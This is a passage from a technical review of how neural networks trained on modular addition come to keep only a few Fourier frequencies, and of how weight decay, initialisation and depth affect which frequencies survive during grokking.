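The runs with p = 53 are the only ones in the table with a different weight decay. At the original setting of 1, those networks never generalised. Nanda and colleagues suggested that a much smaller addition table can be memorised with smaller weights, so stronger decay is needed to favour the general solution. With a decay of 5, the networks ended up with three or four frequencies, only slightly fewer than at p = 113. But the modulus and the number of training pairs had also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of decay.

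At p = 113 they also trained with decays of 0.3 and 3, but they reported only how long grokking took, not how many frequencies remained. They state that weaker decay slows grokking, yet the step counts in the same sentence increase with decay, from about 3,000 at 0.3 to 20,000 at 3. Nanda and Lieberum's results support the statement, since grokking took 60 times as long with a decay of 0.01 as with a decay of 1.

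### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Training loss and test loss barely change during much of the run, so Nanda and colleagues devised two other measures. To compute either one, they first write the scores as a sum of waves in a and b.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting every wave except the constant and those that make up the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p for the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the frequency solution alone.
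- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread across all frequencies, so deleting five should hardly affect them. If the excluded loss is high, the network is getting its training answers from the frequency solution.

During memorisation, which lasted until step 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting its training pairs without the five frequencies. Weight decay was already shrinking every weight by 0.1% per step, but Nanda and Lieberum noted that the total weight still rose a lot, because the gradient of the loss far outweighed the decay.

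The next phase, circuit formation, lasted until step 9,400. Training and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights declined. The network had already fitted the training pairs, so the loss gradient was small enough for weight decay to balance it. Training could therefore continue to reduce the weights in ways that did not raise the training loss. Nanda and colleagues argued that moving to the frequency solution is one such way, because, unlike memorisation, it does not need more weight as the number of training pairs grows.

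Nanda and Lieberum also observed that, early in this phase, weight decay shrank the weight matrices on either side of the neurons until their norms matched those of the other matrices. Weight decay evens out the two weights of a mode in a two-layer linear network in the same way.

In the cleanup phase, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, excluded loss levelled off, restricted loss kept falling, and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. The frequency solution could by then produce the training answers by itself, so the memorised answers no longer reduced the loss enough to offset weight decay. As they shrank, the test loss suddenly fell. Nanda and Lieberum found that the final network still had a lower loss on training pairs than on test pairs, although the restricted loss was the same on both, so some memorised answers must have remained outside the key frequencies.

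### Six to eight frequencies in a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state after each. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one on the same task, with p = 113 and 30% of the pairs. The network had a hidden state of 256 values and used the tanh function. It reached a test loss of zero after about 4,000 of its 20,000 training steps.

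Rangamani found the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) in the embedding, the hidden states and the output matrix. He also counted how many singular directions each weight matrix needed for the network to stay at 100% accuracy. The embedding, the input-to-hidden matrix and the output matrix each needed 12, because each of the six frequencies needs a cosine and a sine. The hidden-to-hidden matrix needed 32. In the output matrix, the 12 directions formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. The other layers mixed frequencies within a direction. For instance, the leading direction of the embedding combined 47 and 29.

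These ranks depend on what the network needs to answer correctly, and the remaining singular values were not zero. The 12 directions of the embedding accounted for only 85% of the sum of its singular values. When Rangamani kept only the remaining directions of the matrices, accuracy fell to chance. In the two-layer linear network, by contrast, weight decay drives modes below the threshold to zero.

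Rangamani then deleted frequencies from the output matrix, first one at a time and then cumulatively in the order of the table.

| Frequency deleted | Accuracy without this one | Accuracy without this and all above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% (chance) |

Deleting any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, and deleting both 47 and 29 left it at 100%. With only frequency 20 left, accuracy fell to 6.2%. In theory, one frequency is enough for any prime p, but at p = 113 its margin is so small that slight imperfections in the trained scores can cancel it. Having several frequencies therefore helps a network with imprecise weights.

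In further runs, trained on 30% to 70% of the pairs, the network kept six to eight frequencies. The rank of the embedding, input-to-hidden and output matrices was always twice the number of frequencies. The transformers in the table above kept fewer frequencies, two to five, but the architecture, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay all differed, so we cannot tell which of them caused the difference.

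The weight decay is particularly hard to compare. Rangamani reports using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.00005, but the effect of that decay depends on how he applied it. If he applied it as AdamW does, an unused weight would have shrunk by only about 1% over the entire run. If he added the penalty to the loss, Adam would have rescaled it. For a weight that gets no other gradient, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by its own typical size, which eventually gives steps close to the full learning rate, so even this small decay could clear away unused weights. Rangamani left open which features of training produce the sparse solution.

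### Does weight decay remove frequencies or only memorised residue?

Weight decay may limit the number of frequencies during the cleanup phase by removing all but the few the network needs. Alternatively, the networks may have settled on their frequencies before cleanup began, in which case cleanup would remove only what was left of the memorised answers.

The timing supports this second reading. At step 7,000, more than 2,000 steps before cleanup, much of the embedding's strength was already in a few frequencies. The transformer's accuracy using only the five key frequencies also improved before its ordinary test accuracy. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) shares this interpretation, in which the general algorithm forms early and noise from the memorised answers hides it until cleanup. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes how such noise could disappear. After the network has fitted the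 training data, weight decay removes weight along directions in which small changes do not affect the training outputs.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found a similar delay in a network with one hidden layer and p = 31. At intervals during training, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. The fitted layer reached 90% accuracy on the unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. The hidden features were still forming over that stretch, as the share of hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. Their optimiser takes steps of fixed length, unlike AdamW, so the timing may not carry over to the transformer.

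Weight decay may have helped choose the frequencies even though they were in place before cleanup, because it had been acting from the first step. An embedding with random initial weights contains all 56 frequencies at roughly similar strength, so something has to weaken about 50 of them. At 0.1% per step, a frequency that the loss gradient stopped supporting at step 1,400 would keep about 0.4% of its strength by step 7,000 and 0.03% by step 9,400. Weight decay was therefore strong enough to remove whole frequencies during circuit formation. The fall in total weight during that phase is consistent with this. So is a run without decay in which excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the frequency solution did not form.

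Frequencies may also disappear during cleanup. Nanda and Lieberum noticed what they called circuit competition between frequencies 25 and 31 from step 12,000 to step 14,000. Their final list of frequencies for the embedding includes 31 but not 25. They did not explain this single observation, but it suggests that the set of frequencies was not completely fixed when cleanup began.

Measures of sparsity cannot show whether a network loses frequencies during training. Nanda and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient, which is high when a few frequencies hold most of the strength, rose sharply during cleanup. It would rise if weak frequencies died out, but also if a residue spread evenly over all frequencies shrank. Weight decay also made the two-layer network of He and colleagues sparser in the frequency domain, but the sparsity they report is within each *neuron*, which moves closer to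 a single frequency. Different neurons can settle on different frequencies, so the network as a whole need not lose any.

Other experiments show that the amount of weight decay can determine whether a network ends up with a working solution. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and decays. Some networks only memorised, some grokked, some never fitted the data, and some fitted the training pairs but later lost them. In the paper's examples, the decay was about 0.00003 for the network that memorised, 0.0001 for the one that grokked and 0.001 for the one that forgot, but the learning rates also differed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* likewise describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the Fourier structure. Both results concern the solution as a whole, so they do not establish that individual frequencies disappear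 one by one as decay increases.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes the general importance of weight decay, because its networks grokked under Adam without it while their total weight kept growing. Grokking therefore does not always require weight decay to remove memorised answers. Decay may still have removed them in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where the total weight fell sharply at the same time as the test loss.

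Weight decay probably removes both whole frequencies and the remains of the memorised solution. Most unused frequencies seem to fade during circuit formation, and cleanup then removes mainly those remains. This does not explain why the transformers end up with two to five frequencies rather than one or twenty. If each frequency had to exceed a threshold set by the decay, as in a two-layer linear network, raising the decay with everything else fixed should lower the count. Nanda and colleagues did not publish frequency counts for different decay strengths at p = 113.

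## An embedding network in which three to five of 29 frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, counted the surviving frequencies in a smaller network at different weight decay strengths. They treated the frequencies as species that compete for limited resources. They also varied the modulus and the embedding size, and rewrote the starting weights to find out which frequencies survive. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference.

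### The network and its test for survival

The network adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, so 29 frequencies are available. An embedding matrix stores 128 trainable values for each of the 59 numbers. The network joins the values for a and b into one list of 256, passes it through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and outputs 59 scores. All weights start as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

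Ding and colleagues trained on 80% of the table, about 2,785 of the 3,481 pairs, for 30,000 steps. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5, so each step removed 0.5% of every weight, five times the rate in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. A weight that got no gradient from the loss halved about every 140 steps.

To measure a frequency, they took the Fourier transform of the embedding. If E_n is the list of 128 values for the number n, the coefficient of frequency k is

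F_k = Σ E_n·e^(−2πikn/59), summed over n from 0 to 58.

F_k is a list of 128 complex values, and the *signal* of frequency k is the sum of their squared magnitudes. The real and imaginary parts of F_k span a plane in the 128-dimensional space. When projected onto this plane, the 59 numbers form a clear circle if the frequency survives and collapse towards the centre if it dies.

In this study, a frequency survives if its signal is still significant at the end of training. The paper gives no numerical cut-off, but the final signals fall into two widely separated groups. Strong decay makes this separation likely. Because the signal is a squared quantity, it shrinks by about 1% per step without support from the loss, so less than one part in 20,000 remains after 1,000 steps. At the default settings, three to five frequencies survive.

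### How many survive

With no weight decay, all 29 frequencies survive and the network does not generalise. As decay increases slightly from zero, with no other setting changed, the number of surviving frequencies gradually drops. The threshold in two-layer linear networks would suggest a change in this direction.

At zero decay, all 29 frequencies survive because a random embedding already contains every frequency and nothing removes the ones that the later layers do not use. An untrained network would pass the same test, so the 29 survivors are not 29 fully learned solutions.

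Strong frequencies in the embedding do not guarantee a low test loss. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values and trained only the later layers, so every frequency kept its initial strength. The test loss was sharply lower when d, the number of embedding values per number, was above 59 than when it was below, although all 29 frequencies were present in both cases. To extract a clean circle from a random embedding, the later layers have to satisfy 2p linear equations with 2d unknowns, which is generally possible only if d is at least p, here 59.

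Some frequencies that survive weak decay may not have had time to fade. If the loss does not sustain a weight, decay alone multiplies it by e^(−300λ) over 30,000 steps at this learning rate. At λ = 0.5 practically nothing remains, but at λ = 0.001 the weight keeps 74% of its size and the signal keeps 55%. Longer runs at the same decay would show which of these frequencies the loss sustains.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that too much decay can shrink all the parameters to zero in a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and p = 113. A fall in the number of surviving frequencies is therefore informative only over the range of decays at which the network still solves the task.

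The number of surviving frequencies also rises with the modulus p. Ding and colleagues kept the embedding at 128 values, varied p and averaged over 100 random trials. The trend was clear for prime moduli. It also held across all moduli from 17 to 97, though the counts varied more because some frequencies cannot distinguish all the answers when p is composite.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found the same trend over a much wider range and offered an explanation. Suppose a network adds up m cosine waves of equal strength, with frequencies drawn at random. They derived that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, once

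m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, this reduces to m > ln p, which is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. Both constants are free, which makes the agreement with the three to five surviving frequencies less impressive. Requiring the same separation with 90% probability raises the threshold at p = 59 to 5.7. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which values describe a trained network. The derivation also relies on approximations, and it estimates how many frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin without explaining why training removes the others.

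Their measured counts fit a logarithmic curve closely for moduli up to 4,999. But they also changed other settings as the modulus grew. In the networks without attention, the L2 penalty fell from 0.005 at the smallest moduli to 0.0000005 at the largest, and the number of neurons was always eight times the modulus. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, more frequencies survive when weight decay is weaker, so the modulus may not explain all of the growth.

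Other networks also often keep only a few frequencies. Abbott and Machta report in a 2024 conference abstract, *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries*, that some much simpler networks use only a sparse subset. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* documents a one-person replication of the transformer experiment that was not peer reviewed. Four frequencies survived at p = 53 and four at p = 113.

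### Which frequencies survive

Ding and colleagues generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, changing the other starting weights and the choice of training pairs. They then calculated how often each frequency in each embedding survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

The initial signals behind this correlation differ only slightly. For random weights of this kind, their standard deviation is about 1/√128 of their mean, or 9%. The strongest of the 29 frequencies typically starts about a fifth above the average.

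A correlation cannot show that a frequency's initial signal affects whether it survives, so Ding and colleagues also changed the signal directly. They took a starting embedding, enlarged or shrank the signal of a single frequency, reversed the Fourier transform and trained as usual. A frequency whose signal started far above the average of the others survived almost every time, while one that started far below it rarely did. In a more extreme test, they gave two randomly chosen frequencies a substantial signal and set all the others to 0.000001. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer its signal was to the stronger one's. Sometimes, though, a frequency that started near zero grew and survived.

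The change in a signal over the first few steps also helps predict whether its frequency survives. All signals shrink at first because of weight decay, and the ones that shrink least are more likely to survive. A linear classifier given the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from dead frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. By comparison, predicting that all 29 frequencies will die is right 90%, 86% or 83% of the time when three, four or five survive. The paper does not report whether the classifier's data contained equal numbers of survivors and dead frequencies. If it did, 83.8% is well above chance; otherwise, the classifier did about as well as always predicting death. A third candidate predictor, how closely a frequency's initial projection resembled a circle, gave inconclusive results.

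Survival rates are averages over many runs, and single runs are harder to predict. 575-lab trained its p = 113 transformer twice with the same settings, seed and training pairs. One run kept frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44, and the other kept those four plus frequency 6. Its documentation attributes the difference to rounding, because a graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order. In the run with four survivors, frequency 6 reached 2.8% of the embedding's variance by step 9,000, then fell to 0.1% by step 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7% at step 12,000 and then also disappeared. Test accuracy had passed 90% at about step 10,000, so this run suggests that whole frequencies can still vanish during cleanup.

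McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 random seeds on addition modulo 91, and each of the 45 frequencies appeared about 10,000 times, an average of about 4.5 frequencies per network. A frequency's chance of surviving therefore depends on the starting weights and on which other frequencies are present, and hardly at all on the value of k. Work by He and colleagues describes a similar competition inside single neurons, where a larger initial magnitude and better-matched phases both help a frequency.

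Initial size predicts the outcome less well in at least one other setting. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer transformer in which any pair of layers can form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copies what followed it. Of the three possible circuits, the one whose weights start largest does not reliably win. The correlation of 0.85 may be partly due to the symmetry of modular addition, where every frequency solves the task equally well on its own.

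### Training with only one or two frequencies

The default network almost always keeps three or more frequencies, so Ding and colleagues tried to force it to use fewer. They first trained a network normally and noted which two frequencies had the strongest signals at the end. Then they returned to the starting embedding, deleted all but one or two frequencies and trained again.

| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | Frequencies after training | Test loss |
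|---|---|---|
| The strongest from the normal run | 4 | Repeated spikes |
| The two strongest from the normal run | 2 | About 10⁻⁷ |
| One at random | At least 3 | Repeated spikes |
| Two at random | At least 3 | Repeated spikes |

The two strongest frequencies from the normal run were enough, and the test loss fell faster than it had with all 29. In the other three cases, frequencies that had started at exactly zero grew back. Deleting a frequency from the embedding leaves the random weights of the later layers in place, and these can pass a gradient back to it. Similarly, in a two-layer linear network, the first weight of a mode can grow from zero as long as the second is not zero.

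None of these runs ended with a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency networks, but only rarely and at the edge of the range of settings they searched. Such networks are probably rare because their margin is small. At p = 59, a single frequency would need an amplitude of about 3,000 to reach a loss of 10⁻⁷.

For two equally weighted frequencies, the margin ranges from 0.014 to 0.168, depending on the pair. The worst pairs would need a total amplitude of about 1,200 to reach the same loss, and the best pairs about 100. A random pair may therefore have failed because both its frequencies gave high scores to the same wrong answers. It may also have failed because it did not suit the random weights in the later layers. The two strongest frequencies, by contrast, came from a run that had already selected them. The paper does not list the pairs it used, so we cannot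 tell these explanations apart.

Ablation after training measures how many frequencies a network depends on, which can be more than the task requires. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency of a normally trained network, it could not do the task. With two frequencies the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. The run trained with only two frequencies succeeded because such a network can increase their amplitudes until the margins are large enough. In a network trained with more, the later layers rely on all of them, and the amplitudes of the two left after ablation are too small.

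Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and suspected that the third frequency is redundant. However, the ablation shows that at least three of the surviving frequencies together produce the correct answers, which the signal alone cannot show.

### Equations for the interactions

Ecologists often describe competing species with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which growth depends on the size of each population and on products of pairs of populations. Ding and colleagues fitted such equations to the signals of all 29 frequencies. The fit was nearly perfect, but when they used the equations to recompute a whole trajectory, small errors accumulated and the result soon became unstable. Each equation has 464 coefficients, so it can easily fit noise.

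They then dropped the products and used a linear equation,

dx/dt = Ax + b,

where x lists the 29 signals, A is a 29 × 29 matrix and b is a list of constants. A positive entry in A means that one frequency's signal goes with faster growth in another's, and a negative entry means the opposite. Ding and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 1,000 steps, first by ordinary regression and then by Lasso, a method that sets most coefficients to zero. Both versions followed the trajectories well, and some pairs of frequencies appeared to cooperate while others competed.

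A good linear fit is weaker evidence here than it seems, because most of the 29 frequencies die out, and a signal that shrinks under weight decay alone follows a linear equation exactly. A linear system can also combine rising and falling exponentials in many ways, so it can easily imitate smooth curves. Ding and colleagues suggest that linear behaviour is unsurprising in very wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training, but their own hidden layers have only 100 neurons, and most of the frequencies in the embedding vanish.

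The linear equation also conflicts with the paper's main finding. If A is invertible and the signals settle, they settle at −A⁻¹b whatever their starting values. Enlarging one frequency at the start would then not affect which frequencies survive, yet in the perturbation experiment it almost entirely determined survival. To fit that result, the coefficients would have to change with the starting weights, so they would describe one run rather than a general law. Lotka–Volterra equations avoid this problem because they multiply signals together, which allows different starting points to lead to different survivors.

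The coefficients are also only statistical associations. A negative coefficient does not show that one frequency suppressed another, because Ding and colleagues did not remove the first and check whether the second grew. The frequencies that occur together in the 100,000 networks of McCracken and colleagues are better evidence of interaction. If a network modulo 91 has frequency 2, it is less likely to have frequency 1 or 4. Frequencies related by doubling combine poorly, as 1 and 2 did at p = 23.

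### What the frequencies compete for

Ding and colleagues use an ecological analogy in which the embedding dimension is the total resource and weight decay constrains it. In support, they show that more frequencies survive as the dimension increases from 16 to 128.

At the default setting, however, dimensions are not scarce. Each frequency needs two dimensions, so all 29 would fit into 58, and the embedding has 128. The surviving frequencies use only six to ten. Besides adding room, increasing the dimension makes the initial signals more equal, so more frequencies start with signals close to the strongest. The spread is about 9% at 128 dimensions, compared with 25% at 16. Ding and colleagues did not measure how much of any resource a frequency uses.

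Adding hidden neurons has the opposite effect. When McCracken and colleagues increased the number of hidden neurons from 128 to 8,196, they found fewer frequencies on average, though they do not fully understand why. If a lack of capacity limited the number of frequencies, the extra neurons should have allowed more to survive.

The loss gradient is a better candidate. Once a few frequencies produce the right answers, the loss is small, and so is the gradient that would keep the other frequencies from decaying. The gradient reaching the embedding peaked at around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000. Ding and colleagues concluded that decay dominates from then on, but this cannot be true of the surviving frequencies, or they would disappear too. Because Adam rescales gradients, even a tiny one can balance decay. No one has measured how the gradient divides among the frequencies.

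Total weight may also be limited, and the effect of this limit depends on the number of layers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all L weight matrices by c multiplies the scores by c^L. If every frequency has its own neurons, the smallest L2 penalty for an amplitude s is therefore proportional to s^(2/L), as it is for a linear mode. The next table uses this rule and the margins for p = 23 to compare the penalties for reaching the same margin. In each column, the penalty for all eleven frequencies is set to 1.

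| Frequencies, in equal shares | Two weight matrices | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 1.60 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 1, 5 and 8 | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| all eleven | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two matrices, dividing the amplitude among more frequencies adds nothing to the penalty, so the solution with the largest margin has the lowest penalty. Each additional frequency increases the penalty when there are three or four matrices, and a solution with three frequencies has a lower penalty than one with eleven. The network of Ding and colleagues has four matrices, counting the embedding.

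McCracken and colleagues observed a change of this kind for moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding, which have two weight matrices, learned all the available frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and further layers reduced it slightly more. They say they do not know why. The penalty calculation is one possible explanation, but it assumes that frequencies share no neurons. It also compares ideal solutions without showing that training finds the one with the lowest penalty.

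Three to five of the 29 frequencies survived under a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.00001 in Adam. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives the rule of thumb that AdamW needs about 1,000 times as much decay for a similar effect. If that rule applies here, the penalty corresponds to an AdamW decay of about 0.01, a fiftieth of the value Ding and colleagues used. In that case, the number of layers appears to matter more than the exact strength of the decay.

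## Two-layer networks that keep every frequency

Most frequencies disappeared from the networks of Ding and colleagues, but a simpler network that He and colleagues trained on modular addition kept all of them. The network has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and adds modulo 23, so 11 frequencies are available. It has no trainable embedding. Each neuron has its own input weight for each of the 23 numbers and uses the same weight whether the number comes first or second. The network was trained on all 529 pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001.

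### One frequency per neuron, eleven in the network

After training, each neuron's input and output weights follow cosine waves of the same frequency k. The input weight for the number n is α·cos(2πkn/p + φ), and the output weight for the answer c is β·cos(2πkc/p + ψ). The output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ, which is the phase rule from Gromov's construction with both inputs sharing one phase. Neurons with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, and the amplitudes α and β are nearly the same in all 512 neurons.

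Each of the 11 frequencies therefore appears in both the input and the output weights, with matching phases. This is stronger evidence of learning than the 29 frequencies that Ding et al. found in the embedding at zero weight decay. He et al. do not state the weight decay of this run. If they used PyTorch's default of 0.01, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only about 1% in 10,000 steps, far too little to remove the other frequencies from each neuron.

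ReLU neurons are hard to analyse, so the theory uses neurons that square their input. He and colleagues justified this by replacing the ReLU in the trained network without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, so the output comes from the |x| part. The square is the simplest smooth function with the same symmetry as |x|.

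### The race inside a neuron

A neuron with random initial weights contains all 11 frequencies, each with its own sizes α and β and its own phase mismatch D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer almost the same probability. The loss gradient then raises the score of the correct answer relative to the average score of all the answers. Summed over the whole addition table, one frequency in one squaring neuron contributes

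(p²/2)·α²β·cos D

to this gap. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero over the table, so no term mixes two frequencies. Following the slope of this expression gives the equations of He and colleagues:

dα/dt = 2pαβ·cos D

dβ/dt = pα²·cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β)·sin D.

The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation and the appendix both give a plus. Under the first two equations, a frequency grows if its mismatch is below 90° and shrinks if it is above. The third always reduces the mismatch towards zero, so a frequency that starts above 90° shrinks at first and grows later.

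For neurons that start with α = β, He and colleagues derived from the equations that α²β·sin D stays constant, so when α²β has grown eightfold, sin D has fallen to an eighth of its initial value. This explains why the phases are already well aligned while the weights are still small.

The next table shows solutions to the equations for four frequencies that start at the same size, with α = β, but have different mismatches. It lists the size of β as a multiple of its starting value.

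| Initial mismatch | When the best-matched frequency has grown 10-fold | When it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 100 |
| 45° | 6.4 | 15 |
| 90° | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 135° | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A neuron's effect on the scores is proportional to α²β, which differs even more between frequencies. In the last column, the frequency that started at 0° has almost 20,000 times the effect of the one that started at 90°. The gap widens this quickly because growth is faster than exponential, as it is for a mode in a three-layer linear network.

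A larger initial size can make up for a poor phase match. The time a frequency needs to take off is inversely proportional to its initial size, so one that starts with a 90° mismatch overtakes a perfectly matched one if it starts more than 21% larger. At 135°, it has to start 65% larger. In a neuron with random weights, the initial sizes typically vary by about half their mean, so size will often matter more than phase. He and colleagues proved that, in the simpler case of equal initial sizes, the frequency with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron with high probability.

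These equations describe only early training, when the winning frequency grows and the losing ones stay close to their initial size instead of shrinking to zero. Once the network's predictions are confident, the loss gradient fades and the frequencies stop competing. Removing what remains of the losing frequencies then requires weight decay.

### Why no frequency goes missing

Each neuron learns only one of the eleven frequencies, but the network can still keep all eleven because different neurons can learn different ones. While the weights are small, the equations for one neuron don't depend on any other neuron, so the frequency one neuron learns doesn't affect which frequency another learns.

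The early gradient also doesn't push neurons toward different frequencies. It depends on the gap between the correct answer and the average answer, which is the same for every mixture of frequencies with the same total amplitude. The advantage of a mixture is a larger gap between the correct answer and the closest wrong one, but this has little effect on the gradient while all the answers are almost equally likely.

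Chance is enough to produce the variety. If each of the 512 neurons settled on one of the 11 frequencies at random, each frequency would get about 47 neurons, give or take 7, and the probability of at least one frequency being missing would be about 10⁻²⁰. With 50 neurons that probability would be about 9%, and with 20 neurons one or two frequencies would typically be missing. These figures assume that the neurons settle on frequencies independently throughout training, which the theory supports only for the early stage. The figures agree with the finding by He and colleagues that the full set of frequencies appears when the hidden layer is wide enough.

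Ding and colleagues' network lacks this independence because all its neurons receive the inputs through a shared embedding. If a frequency fades from the embedding, every neuron loses it. This may help explain why McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies after adding a trainable embedding to a network with one hidden layer.

Neurons can compete later in training, especially if they square their input. He et al. report that quadratic networks often train unstably because a few neurons with well-matched initial phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. This imbalance is less severe with ReLU neurons. Once its phases match, a ReLU neuron's output grows with the product αβ, so α and β grow exponentially at a rate that does not depend on their size. A neuron that starts twice as large as another therefore stays about twice as large.

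### How eleven waves single out the right answer

Suppose that N squaring neurons share each frequency, that every neuron has the same strength s = α²β, and that the phases within each frequency are balanced. He and colleagues proved that the score of each candidate answer is then sN/2 times one of the following:

- p/2 − 1 for the correct answer a + b
- p/4 − 1 for each of the doubled inputs, 2a and 2b
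- −1 for every other answer.

(This is for two different inputs. If a = b, the three peaks coincide and the correct answer scores p − 1.)

For p = 23 and the inputs 9 and 17, the correct answer, 3, scores 10.5 in these units. The answers 18 and 11, which are the remainders of the doubled inputs, each score 4.75, and the other twenty answers score −1. The network approximates an indicator function, which is 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else, but with two false peaks half as high, measured from −1. Larger weights widen the gaps between the correct answer's score and the others, so the probability of the correct answer can come as close to 1 as we like.

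The formula comes from summing over neurons. Squaring one neuron's combined input and multiplying by its output wave gives three terms, all scaled by cos²(πk(a − b)/p). One is the useful wave cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ, through 2φ and 4φ, and cancel when summed over neurons with balanced phases. Three neurons per frequency are enough, with phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. Adding the useful waves over all 11 frequencies produces the peak at a + b.

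The scaling factor causes the false peaks, and it appears because both inputs use the same weights. When the two inputs have separate weights and separate random phases, as in Gromov's construction, the terms that produce the false peaks also cancel.

The same factor makes a single frequency even less reliable than its small margin suggests. For p = 23 and k = 1, the factor is 1 when the inputs are equal but only 0.005 when they are 11 apart, so the network gets almost no signal for those pairs. Other frequencies are weak on different pairs, so in this architecture a mixture strengthens the signal where one frequency is weak, as well as lowering the scores of wrong answers.

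To measure the benefit, He and colleagues built predictors by hand with fewer frequencies and averaged the loss over every possible combination of frequencies. Each predictor had 128 neurons of equal strength and evenly spread phases.

| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Random guessing would give a loss of 3.14. Across the sets of eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss is more than three times its average, so a few poor combinations account for most of the loss.

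The phases matter as much as the frequencies. With all 11 frequencies but phases drawn only from the first 72° of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing. It fell to 0.002 for a range of 144° and to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for 216°, but rose to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 288°. This rise makes sense because the unwanted terms contain only 2φ and 4φ, so phases spread over half a circle already cancel them, and 216° is closer to half a circle than 288° is to a full one.

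Every predictor has the same number of neurons with the same strength, so none has larger weights than another, and the comparison isolates the benefit of spreading a fixed amount of weight over more frequencies. It does not measure how well a trained network would do with fewer frequencies, since training could compensate by enlarging the weights, as it did in the two-frequency network of Ding and colleagues.

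### The grokking run

To study generalisation, He and colleagues trained the network on a random 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2.0. At a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.02% per step, a fifth of the rate in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve about every 3,500 steps.

When memorisation ended, at around step 2,200, the network answered all the training pairs and about 70% of the test pairs correctly. Most of this apparent generalisation comes from the architecture. The network treats 9 + 17 and 17 + 9 identically, so when it learns one order it also learns the other. About 72% of the test pairs should have their reversed pair in the training set. The network failed completely on the remaining test pairs.

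The symmetry also affected the order of memorisation. The network first learned training pairs whose reversed versions were also in the training set. It learned the other training pairs last. It had initially got a few of these right by chance, but at about step 1,000 its accuracy on them had fallen to zero.

He and colleagues then tracked how well the phases matched and how concentrated each neuron was on one frequency. At the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a dominant frequency, but with noise from others. Between then and about step 10,000, the loss gradient kept enlarging the dominant frequencies while weight decay pruned the weaker ones. The neurons became more concentrated, the weights kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply. After that, the gradient was too small to keep the weights growing, so they began to shrink, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

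In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the total weight was already falling while the frequency solution formed. A network can therefore move from memorised answers to a general solution without its total weight falling. The two runs also differ in architecture and rate of decay, so we cannot tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

The pruning happens inside individual neurons, and He and colleagues do not report how many frequencies the whole network kept. They counted 11 frequencies when training on the full table, which does not show that all 11 remain with a weight decay of 2.0.

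### The solution with the largest margin

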